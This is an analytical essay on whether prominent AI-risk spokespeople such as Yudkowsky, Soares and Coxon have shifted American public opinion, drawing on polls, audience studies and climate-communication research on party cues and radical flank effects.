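Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of safety researchers whether they support a worldwide ban on superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's supporters and critics in the field are both guessing how many of their colleagues agree with them.

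## What hearing these voices does to public opinion

Pollsters have asked the public about extinction by AI much more often than anyone has asked safety researchers about it, so polls can show whether public opinion changed as the spokespeople became famous. Hearing one of them could change four things, though one change doesn't automatically lead to the next. A listener might learn that some experts fear AI (awareness), come to think a catastrophe more likely (belief), want governments to deal with it before other problems (priority), or do something about it, such as voting differently (action).

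### Three years of the same question

YouGov, a polling company, has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". These are the shares who said they were very or somewhat concerned:

| When YouGov asked | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
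| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The series starts just too late to measure the TIME article's effect on public opinion. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the question at the beginning of April 2023, a few days after the article and the pause letter came out, and there seems to be no comparable figure from before they were published.

In Britain, the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten points in 2023, after six years of tracking, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). But ChatGPT, the pause letter, the TIME article, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came within about six months of one another, so the tracker can't separate their effects.

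American concern about extinction from AI then faded. YouGov (2023) found that 43% were concerned in November 2023, and MarketingProfs reported YouGov's lowest figure, 36%, about a year later, less than two months after Hinton won the Nobel Prize. The spokespeople were not making more Americans worry about extinction in 2024.

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025. YouGov (2025) had measured concern at 43% that June, and YouGov (2026) measured it at 45% the following spring. The polls had margins of error of about 4 and 3.8 points, so the margin on the difference between them is

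√(4² + 3.8²) ≈ 5.5 points

The real change could therefore have been anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 7. Readers of the book could not have produced a visible rise on their own. If a million Americans had read it and half of them had become newly concerned, the national figure would have risen by about 0.2 points. Only the publicity could have reached enough people to change a poll result noticeably.

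Concern rose by eight points between March 2025 and the spring of 2026, but six of those points had already appeared by June 2025, three months before the book was published. Comparing only the first and last figures would therefore greatly overstate the book's influence.

This is one reason a change after an event may not result from it. Another is that public concern can make a spokesperson famous, since people who are already worried are more likely to buy a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or share a post about companies gambling with their lives. Steady concern doesn't prove that spokespeople had no effect either, because it might have fallen without them.

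### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

By September 2026, liberals were much more concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity, a difference the national average did not show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. Three years later, the figures were 61% and 44%.

The Coxon post can't explain all of this, because a gap between the parties had appeared before he resigned. In a YouGov survey from early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. In a poll about ten days after the post, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very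 serious.

Liberals and conservatives could have heard the same warnings and reacted differently. Politicians may also have helped divide them, as they have on climate change. Since 2023 Sanders has taken up the cause on the left, while Sacks, on behalf of a Republican administration, has attacked "doomers". The polls can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, but they make it hard to credit the spokespeople with persuading the public as a whole.

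Quinnipiac University has asked a broader question before and after the book and the post, which is whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. According to *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026), published in March, the share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55%. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose more, from 56% to 70%. Worries about work therefore explain the growing pessimism about AI at least as well as anything Yudkowsky and Soares wrote.

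Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the second poll with that title, came three weeks after the Coxon post and put the share expecting more harm at 53%, hardly different from March. The post was the most widely seen warning in the field's history, but it apparently did not make Americans gloomier about AI in their own lives. The poll question isn't ideal for detecting the post's effect, though, because someone could believe that AI might kill everyone by 2030 and still find it useful for homework now.

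The same September poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is well above YouGov's 45% from the spring, but the gap isn't a reliable measure of the post's effect because the two polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than "will cause the end of the human race".

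The answer options also affected the results. Eighteen per cent of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Excluding the unsure raises YouGov's figure to 45 out of 83, or 54%. The remaining 19-point gap may partly reflect a real increase in concern, but nobody can tell how much.

### How worried is "concerned"?

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities suspected that YouGov's question about extinction made people sound more frightened than they were. People who say they are "concerned" about extinction could mean that they think it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they often worry about it. An earlier question in YouGov's April poll had also mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which may have influenced the answers. To check this, YouGov ran a modified version later that month and got about the same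 result, but the meaning of "concerned" was still ambiguous.

Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults that April and asked about likelihood and worry separately. It estimated that 9% of the public thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. YouGov had set no time limit in its question, and 44% of its respondents had called extinction very or somewhat likely. Someone who expected extinction around the year 2500 could consistently call it likely in the YouGov poll and unlikely in the Rethink Priorities poll.

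Adults were even less worried about AI in their daily lives, with an estimated 72% worrying little or not at all about its negative effects. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, behind asteroids and far below the 42% who picked nuclear war. More people expected AI to do good (48%) than harm (31%).

This was three weeks after the TIME article, while Yudkowsky was giving his long interviews. Many people had evidently heard that AI might be dangerous, or were willing to believe it when a pollster raised the subject, but for very few was it one of their main fears.

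### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

Twenty-five per cent of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who thought it likely and did. So about 7% of the people who expected extinction (2 out of 27) ranked AI that highly, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). These figures are rough because the percentages are rounded, but believing that AI would probably wipe out humanity seems to have made people barely more likely to treat it as a political priority. Most of the voters who did rank AI highly must have had other reasons, and jobs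 are an obvious candidate.

It is a little unfair to say these voters "don't care". Some may think extinction is centuries away, or that no politician can prevent it, and a person struggling to pay the rent may reasonably vote on prices. Others probably hadn't thought about it until the pollster asked. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thought the danger would stay theoretical for voters until they saw its effects in their own lives, after which opinion could change very fast. He compared it to abortion, where polls had shown that overturning Roe v. Wade would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

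Support for making AI risk a priority is much higher in some surveys because respondents don't have to give up any other priority. In July 2023, 70% of voters in a national poll agreed with the extinction statement, which calls the risk "a global priority", but they could agree with it and still support many other global priorities. A question that lets people choose only two issues is a better guide to what voters will raise with politicians.

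### Support for a ban

The public favored a cautious AI policy before Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book, so the book can't explain that caution. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 51% supported the pause the open letter had called for and 25% opposed it, while YouGov found 58–61% support using different wordings. About 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

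In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters about the superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the ban and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

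Common Dreams presented the poll alongside Coxon's warning, so readers could easily have assumed that one had led to the other. The report didn't say when the interviews took place, but Coxon posted on the evening of Tuesday 8 September and Data for Progress released its results the next day. That would have left less than a day to question 1,300 people, weight their answers and publish. Nearly all respondents, and probably all, must have answered before they could have heard of him. If anything, the poll is a useful baseline, showing that about two thirds of voters already liked the bill.

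The small gap between the parties in support for the bill is surprising, because Democrats and Republicans differ so much about how serious the risks are. Republicans may support the bill for other reasons, such as distrust of technology companies. People also agree easily to a proposal when the only alternative is to oppose it.

Many people choose a middle option when a poll offers one. Quinnipiac's September poll gave four options for the pace of development: 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reported from its own poll that month that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The 68% who supported the bill therefore probably include many people who would accept a weaker measure. Their preferred policy is closer to what Amodei asked for after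 Coxon's post than to what Yudkowsky has demanded since 2023.

Support in a poll isn't political action, and the clearest action has been about data centres. William Lawrence, who co-founded the climate group Sunrise Movement, won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August 2026, partly by appealing to voters' fears about data centres. He cited the researchers' warnings about AI in a video the month after he won.

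### Before and after a video

A study that questions the same people before and after they hear a warning gives better evidence of cause and effect than a national poll. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that wants the public to know about existential risks, ran an early study of this kind. Otto, who works there, described it in *Paper Summary* (2023).

The researchers ran ten surveys, each with 50 Americans or Dutch people. Each survey used a different news article or video, including a video of Musk, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, a Washington Post opinion piece and a CNN segment headlined with a warning from Hawking. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched the item, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did.

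The participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction. Otto counted someone's awareness as increased if they moved AI up the list or added it for the first time. By this measure, awareness increased in 26% to 64% of viewers, depending on the item, and in 40% on average.

This second measure is weak. A person who has just watched a video about AI will naturally think of AI when asked what could end the world, whether or not the video persuaded them. Otto also counted every increase as a success and every decrease as no effect. Suppose a video did nothing, but by chance ten of fifty viewers moved AI up their lists and ten moved it down. The researchers would have reported that the video raised the awareness of 20% of viewers.

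The average estimate doesn't have that flaw, since decreases cancel out increases. But the study had no control group that watched something unrelated, and the participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers didn't check how long the effect lasted. The participants came from Prolific, an online service whose American members are more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole. So the study shows only that people will give higher estimates immediately after hearing a warning.

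### Was it Stephen Hawking?

The CNN segment seemed to work especially well. One reader of the summary suggested that this was because people saw Hawking as a genius and he was not divisive, unlike Musk or PewDiePie. That would be a messenger effect, where who delivers a message changes how persuasive it is.

Another reader found problems with this explanation. A CNBC article in the same study was also mostly about Hawking, and its effect was unremarkable. Hawking also isn't the main speaker in the CNN segment, since more than three quarters of it, from 1:20 to the end at 5:51, is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who has written about the dangers of AI. The reader thought Barrat was simply a very good speaker.

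The comparison is inconclusive because the segment and the article also differed in format, length and argument. It does show how easily people can credit a famous name with an effect that may have had another cause.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about the book, and he and Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer there, surveyed the audience. They reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Neither man was a neutral observer, because Soares was measuring his own persuasiveness and Kestin had moderated the event, though the paper is open about its limitations.

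At the event, Soares talked for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety, including Patel and Collier's point about systems trained on human writing. Before and after the event, audience members answered AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

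About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer: 29 went up, 6 went down and 54 stayed where they were. The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Heard about the topic before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
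| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

This pattern makes sense because someone who has read a great deal about AI risk has probably already heard Soares's arguments and has less to learn from them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have learned more from the objections, but this is little more than a guess because only two of the ten experts changed their answers.

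The size of the changes is less certain than it looks in the table. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the analysis used the midpoint of each. A move from 59% to 61% would therefore count as a rise of 20 points, while a move from 41% to 59% would count as no change. People also reported how much they had known beforehand only at the end of the event, when an hour with Soares might have changed what they meant by knowing "a little".

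The audience was unusual as well. The average attendee arrived thinking the chance of catastrophe was about 50%, while the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%. Forty people filled in the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker who was still in the room, though their answers were anonymous.

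Even so, the result is interesting because Soares gained support while defending the field's most pessimistic position against objections. The results from the 15 newcomers in this audience don't support critics' fear that such claims would put newcomers off. Those critics could reply that newcomers who find such claims absurd don't go to the talk.

Agreement that AI risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because it had little room to rise. The share who agreed strongly went from 73% to 85%. Nobody asked the audience to rank AI against other problems or checked what they did a month later.

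### Extinction as a campaign message

Campaigners usually care more about whether a message gets people to act than whether it raises their p(doom). In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

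They offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, so a message like "everyone dies" makes them defensive. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unreal. And they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

Extinction performed badly in their message test, but the test does not show which of these explanations, if any, is right. The first is the least convincing. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed opinion although it is about almost everybody dying. They reply that people in 1983 remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That is a good reply, but it implies that people can face the thought of mass death when the danger seems real. The trouble with extinction by AI would then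 be that it seems unreal, which is their third explanation.

Internet search data show a similar pattern. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. A search is a small action, but people do it without a pollster prompting them.

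Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. A safety researcher could object that this risks getting the wrong rules. A law protecting teenagers from chatbots would do very little to stop a superintelligence. The study also came out ten months before the Coxon post, which spread much further than one would expect of the weakest theme.

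### Warnings from executives and a real incident

In the summer of 2026, the opinion research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each line. It reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

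In the first round, in late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The details of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in became public before the second round, in August, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a description of the incident. The new script persuaded people in both camps, and the danger no longer sounded like conjecture. Most of the participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

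The two scripts differed in more than whether they featured a messenger or an event. The second added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a line about AI making people dumber with one about AI being dehumanising. Focus groups are small, and Engagious published no figures for the size of the effect. The finding is plausible and fits both Jain's view of theoretical dangers and the weak results for abstract warnings about extinction, but it needs a proper experiment before anyone relies on it.

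The participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, including safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. So campaigners for those policies may not need to persuade people that extinction is a risk. The spokespeople would still need to do so if they wanted a worldwide ban, since fear of extinction is the main reason for one.

The audience studies show that a warning can raise people's stated belief in the danger within minutes, especially among people who are new to the subject. The search figures and The Argument's poll suggest that the priority people give the danger has changed much less. There is almost no evidence on whether warnings lead people to act, because hardly any studies have tracked what people did after hearing one.

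### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows whether it matters who gives the warning. Yudkowsky, Bengio and Coxon differ in credentials and manner, but they also say different things, so comparing reactions to their interviews would not separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of what was said.

Surveys about trust are the nearest substitute. In autumn 2025, two weeks after the book came out, the research firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust for guidance on AI safety. The trusted groups listed in its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), available on the Future of Life Institute's website, included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders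 of AI companies.

These answers seem to favour Bengio or Russell over Altman. But what people say about trust may not predict what persuades them. The liberals in the focus groups found the executives' warnings fairly convincing, perhaps because a warning about one's own product is more believable than praise for it. People also usually hear from a particular person rather than "an AI researcher at a university" in general, and that person's accent or clothes may affect how they respond.

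In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, women were more supportive of a pause in AI development than men, and men were about one and a half times as likely to oppose it. This doesn't fit very well with what some people in AI safety suspect, which is that the field's spokespeople put women off because most of them are men. But women might have been even more supportive if they had heard the case from other women, and a poll can't show whether they would have been.

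An experiment could test whether the speaker matters by changing only the speaker. Researchers would write one short warning and randomly assign people to groups. Each of four groups would read the warning under a different name, either a professor who had won the Turing Award, an employee who had just resigned from an AI company, a company's chief executive, or a self-taught writer who had studied the danger for twenty years. A fifth group would see the warning with no name, and a sixth would read about something unrelated. Because the wording of the warning would be the same, any difference between the named groups would be a messenger effect.

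Such a study would have to be much larger than those described above. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a group in which 45% of people are concerned and one in which 50% are, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, or more than 9,000 for all six. The Harvard study had 89. Reaching the required number is achievable, since YouGov questioned more than twice as many people as that in April 2023.

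A second version could also vary the claim. Half of each group would read that extinction is almost certain, and the other half that there is a 10% chance of it. This would show whether a famous scientist can make near-certainty credible, and whether an unknown writer would be more convincing with the lower number. Researchers could contact everyone again a month later to see whether the effect had lasted, and whether anyone now ranked AI higher among political issues or had signed a petition or written to a politician.

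With one extra question, the same experiment could measure how people perceive the range of views in the field. After reading the warning, participants would guess what share of safety researchers think extinction is more likely than not. If participants who read the near-certain version guessed much higher than the others, that would be the first direct evidence that a single prominent voice can change what outsiders think the whole field believes.

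## Climate science's public faces as a comparison

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI's spokespeople, but social scientists have been studying climate spokespeople for much longer. The climate debate also began with a technical warning about a danger most people couldn't see for themselves, and became one of the most partisan in American politics.

### A scientist, a politician and an activist

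James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a US Senate committee in June 1988 that global warming had already begun. People listened to him because of his research, much as they later listened to Hinton. Al Gore had been vice president and the Democratic candidate for president before he presented *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary that made him the cause's most famous advocate. Greta Thunberg was a 15-year-old with no degree or public office when she began a school strike outside the Swedish parliament in 2018. By her movement's count, more than 10 million people have joined the strikes that followed.

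AI safety has rough equivalents to climate science's public faces. Hinton, Bengio and Russell are scientists, and Sanders is a politician. Yudkowsky is closest to the activist, since he also lacks formal standing and demands far more than governments are willing to do. Unlike the activist, he had spent two decades on the subject before he became famous. Coxon has no obvious counterpart among the three climate figures, because none of them had worked for the industry they criticised.

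Scientists often worry that they will lose the public's trust if they campaign. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, cites evidence that they can call for widely accepted measures, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions, without losing credibility. Calling for a more disputed measure, such as building nuclear power plants, is riskier. If the same is true of AI, Hinton and Bengio risk little credibility by asking for safety standards but would risk much more by endorsing airstrikes on data centres.

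### How climate change became partisan

Republicans and Democrats reacted to climate change in similar ways when it first attracted political attention, as Egan and Mullin (2023) note in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*. One explanation for their later divergence is the out-group cue, a signal from a rival party's politicians that pushes people towards the opposite view. Voters who can't judge the science themselves rely on shortcuts, according to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), and a party's position is one of the easiest to use. For example, a Republican who knows nothing about climate science might reject Al Gore's position on it because she usually disagrees with him.

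In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) looked for this effect in American opinion. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism for each quarter from 2001 to 2014 and for each year from 1986 to 2014. They also used software to search news coverage for messages from each party's leading figures, and for other things that might have made people more sceptical. With series this long, researchers can check whether scepticism rose after the news changed, which they can't do with a single poll.

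"Party Cues in the News", by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, found that changes in climate scepticism, including among Republican voters, were associated with messages from politicians, especially Democrats. In its account, Democrats took up the cause first, the news reported what they said, and Republican voters moved the other way. This is surprising because people more often blame Republican politicians and the fossil fuel industry for teaching voters to doubt the science. It implies that a politician can harm a cause by becoming famous for supporting it.

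The polls can't prove this, since much else changed in those years, including the economy. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran a survey experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They took the results as further evidence that the messages cause scepticism. But the site's users aren't typical of the country, and such an experiment mainly measures immediate reactions.

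Other researchers disagree about how much party cues matter. Skytte (2025) found in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* that cues in real news reports barely changed most people's views on policy. That weakens the case that any one report has a large effect, though small effects could still add up over twenty years. George Marshall, replying to Merkley and Stecula in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, thought that attitudes also come from people's innate biases, life experience and the groups they belong to.

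Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, offers some evidence that identity and upbringing don't fully explain conservatives' doubts about climate change. Many American conservatives doubt both climate change and evolution, but Tesler found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change and had no influence on their views about evolution. If their doubts about climate change came only from identity and upbringing, following the news should have made little difference to those doubts too.

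However, Tesler's finding doesn't show whose words mattered. A conservative who follows the news hears Democrats demand action and Republicans reject it, so she could be reacting against one party or following the other. Zhou (2016) found that appeals for climate action could backfire among Republicans, and argued that people interested in politics are better at recognising which views belong to which party. Someone who had never noticed that climate change was a Democratic cause would not oppose action for that reason.

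### The Greta Thunberg effect

Sabherwal, Ballew and colleagues (2021), in *The Greta Thunberg Effect*, examined whether a famous activist might move people to act, the step with the least evidence for AI. They used a nationally representative survey of 1,303 American adults from November 2019 and analysed the 1,214 who answered enough questions. Respondents rated how familiar they were with Thunberg, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). They also said how likely they were to take each of 13 actions on global warming, such as attending a rally or voting for a candidate because of the issue, if someone they liked and respected asked them to.

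People who knew more about Thunberg were more willing to act. Each step up the familiarity scale was associated with intentions 0.15 points higher on a five-point scale, after controlling for age and political ideology. Someone extremely familiar with her would therefore score about 0.6 points higher (4 × 0.15) than a similar person who had never heard of her. The difference was about 0.4 points when Sabherwal and colleagues also controlled for general support for climate activists.

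This pattern varied with politics but not with age. Familiarity with Thunberg was directly associated with stronger intentions to act among liberals, but not among conservatives. Conservatives had heard more criticism of her from their own side, since President Trump had publicly mocked her, and knowing of someone doesn't imply approving of them. Conservatives who knew of her did have slightly more faith that people like them could achieve something together, which was associated with slightly stronger intentions.

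These findings don't show that Thunberg caused anyone to act. All the answers came from a single survey, and people who already planned to march for the climate would naturally know who she was. Sabherwal and colleagues say they can't draw firm causal conclusions but argue that this reverse explanation fits worse. Their model explained 48% of the variation in people's intentions, while a reversed model explained only 9% of the variation in familiarity with her.

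This comparison is less helpful than it looks. The correlation between familiarity and intentions was 0.28, which doesn't show whether either one influences the other. On its own, familiarity would account for only about 8% of the variation in intentions (0.28 squared). Most of the 48% explained by the model must come from other factors in it, such as ideology and faith in collective action. A survey about Yudkowsky would also leave the direction of influence unclear, because most people who know his name were already interested in AI.

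If the effect is real, it may not apply to every activist. That faith in collective action accounted for nearly half of the link between familiarity and intentions, and Thunberg has told audiences that there is still time to turn things around. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that everyone will die unless the whole world agrees to a ban, which could easily leave those readers with less faith in collective action, as MacAskill feared.

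### Can radicals help moderates?

Some of Yudkowsky's supporters hoped in 2023 that he would make milder proposals look reasonable. This would be a positive radical flank effect, in which radicals increase support for a movement's moderates. The effect could also be negative if people who dislike the radicals decide that the whole movement is unreasonable.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. The first was about animal rights and the second about climate change. In each, people read about one activist group and then about another. The second group was always moderate, and everyone read the same description of it. Only the first group varied, in two separate ways:

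- **Its agenda.** In the climate experiment, the group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year.
- **Its tactics.** The group held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or it damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

People liked the moderate group better after reading about radical tactics:

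| Average rating of the moderate group | After moderate tactics | After radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (1–7) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (0–100) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate (0–100) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The effects were small, with support rising in both experiments by about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The moderates seem to have gained by contrast, since people who had just read about stone-throwing also rated the moderates' tactics as less radical and identified more with the moderates. The effect did not depend on whether people were Republicans, Democrats or independents.

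One group's radical agenda had almost no effect on support for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group averaged about 71 out of 100 whether the other group wanted to end fossil fuels in 15 years or in one. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders notice what activists do more than what they demand. The radical groups themselves lost support in every case. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda reduced support for the group that held it from 4.5 to 2.5 out of 7.

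Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a positive effect. People read about the two groups in quick succession, which encourages comparison, while in real life months might pass between hearing of one and the other. Opponents might also persuade the public that the two groups are the same, which could cancel or even reverse the benefit.

Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, studied how people respond to reading about only one protest, as newspaper readers often do. Their 1,907 British participants could earn up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers. Each then read one news-style report about moderate or radical climate activists, written in a neutral or negative tone, and decided how much of their earnings to give to a climate charity.

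Participants rated the radical tactics lower than the moderate ones for both acceptability (42 vs. 58 out of 100) and effectiveness (34 vs. 45). But they gave almost as much money after reading about radicals (20.9% of their earnings) as after reading about moderates (22.1%). The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the true effect of radical tactics on giving could have been anything from a fall of 3.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.5.

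The tone of the report may have mattered slightly more. People gave 20.2% after a negative report and 22.9% after a neutral one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A negative report also made the activists seem less acceptable, though no less effective. The experiment didn't test the radical flank effect, because nobody read about a second group. The results suggest that people can dislike radicals without giving much less to their cause, at least when the cause is familiar and only a few pence are at stake.

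### A movement whose best-known voice wants a shutdown

Yudkowsky's agenda is radical by the standards of his field, but he pursues it by writing books and giving interviews. If AI works like climate change, his demands should do little to make moderate safety researchers more popular. Going by the experiments, the moderates would benefit more clearly if protesters smashed the windows of an AI company, though the protesters themselves would become less popular.

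The airstrike proposal is harder to classify. It is part of Yudkowsky's agenda, because he wants governments to use airstrikes to enforce a treaty, but someone who saw only the headline "Bomb the Data Centers" might take it for a violent tactic. The radical activists in the animal rights experiment also sometimes advocated violence, which may have contributed to the contrast there. Nobody has tested whether a call for state violence has the same effect.

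The moderates in these experiments also benefited because every participant learned that they existed. Outsiders who know only Yudkowsky can't contrast him with anyone, and may assume that he speaks for the whole field. The potential donor who told MacAskill that AI safety meant stopping AI seems to have made this mistake. Sacks and Andreessen encourage it by calling everyone from Yudkowsky to supporters of ordinary regulation a doomer. Simpson and colleagues thought a movement's opponents might do this.

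Even a positive effect might not change any laws. Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies in general. So Yudkowsky might at best make a group like the Center for AI Safety look more sensible without increasing support for regulation.

The public may also not find a shutdown very radical. About two thirds of likely voters supported Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, so Yudkowsky may be closer to the typical voter than to the typical safety researcher on this question. The permanence of Yudkowsky's ban and his willingness to back it with force would probably put off more people.

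### Americans' views of AI scientists and climate scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, compared how Americans see the two kinds of scientist. They used national surveys with about 1,500 to 1,700 people each, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities. Higher numbers are better on every line except the last two:

| | Climate scientists (2023) | AI scientists (2025) |
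|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.67 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives | 1.32 | 0.28 |
| Variation that ideology explains | 31% | 2% |

Americans considered AI scientists nearly as competent as climate scientists but much less trustworthy. They rated AI scientists worst on unintended consequences, which is close to what safety researchers have been warning about. Trust in climate scientists was also limited. A Pew survey cited in *There is not one public* found that only 23% of Americans in 2016 thought concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time.

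Liberals rated both groups more highly than conservatives did, but the gap was almost five times as large for climate scientists. The 13 ratings average about 3.3 for climate scientists and 3.0 for AI scientists. If each average lies halfway between those of liberals and conservatives, liberals gave climate scientists about 3.9 and AI scientists 3.1, while conservatives gave climate scientists about 2.6 and AI scientists 2.8. These rough estimates suggest that AI scientists' lower average comes from liberals' ratings, and that conservatives may even have slightly preferred AI scientists.

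It isn't clear what this means for the safety field, because many people who hear "AI scientists" probably think of those who build AI. Distrust of AI's builders could make the public more willing to believe a critic like Coxon, but it could equally make people suspicious of anyone who has worked in AI, including Hinton and Bengio.

### Could Sanders make AI safety partisan?

Walter and colleagues concluded that AI had not become politicised in the United States "at least yet", but they collected their last data in February 2025, a year before Sanders took up superintelligence in earnest. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, Sanders is a risky champion because a prominent left-wing senator could make Republicans more sceptical of a danger they might otherwise take seriously.

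The polls don't show such a backlash so far. Liberals have become much more worried about AI ending humanity since 2023, while conservatives have barely changed. An out-group cue from Sanders should have made conservatives less concerned. The figures look more like an in-group cue, with liberals following politicians they already trusted. However, conservatives might also have become more concerned if someone else had championed the cause, in which case a backlash could have kept their concern from rising.

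Republicans have also heard conflicting views from their own side. Sacks dismissed the danger, but it alarmed Cruz, and Bannon praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Sanders, an independent, has never led the Democratic Party the way Gore did when he ran for president. As long as some well-known Republicans also warn of the danger, a conservative can accept the warning without feeling that she has joined the other side.

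Most Republicans in the September poll supported the ban, but support for a policy can change once voters learn whose idea it is. Researchers could test this by describing the same bill to different groups of Republicans as a proposal from Sanders, as a proposal from Cruz, or without naming a sponsor. If support was much lower in the Sanders group than in the group with no sponsor, the bill's supporters would have good reason to look for a Republican to lead on it.

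### Where the comparison fails

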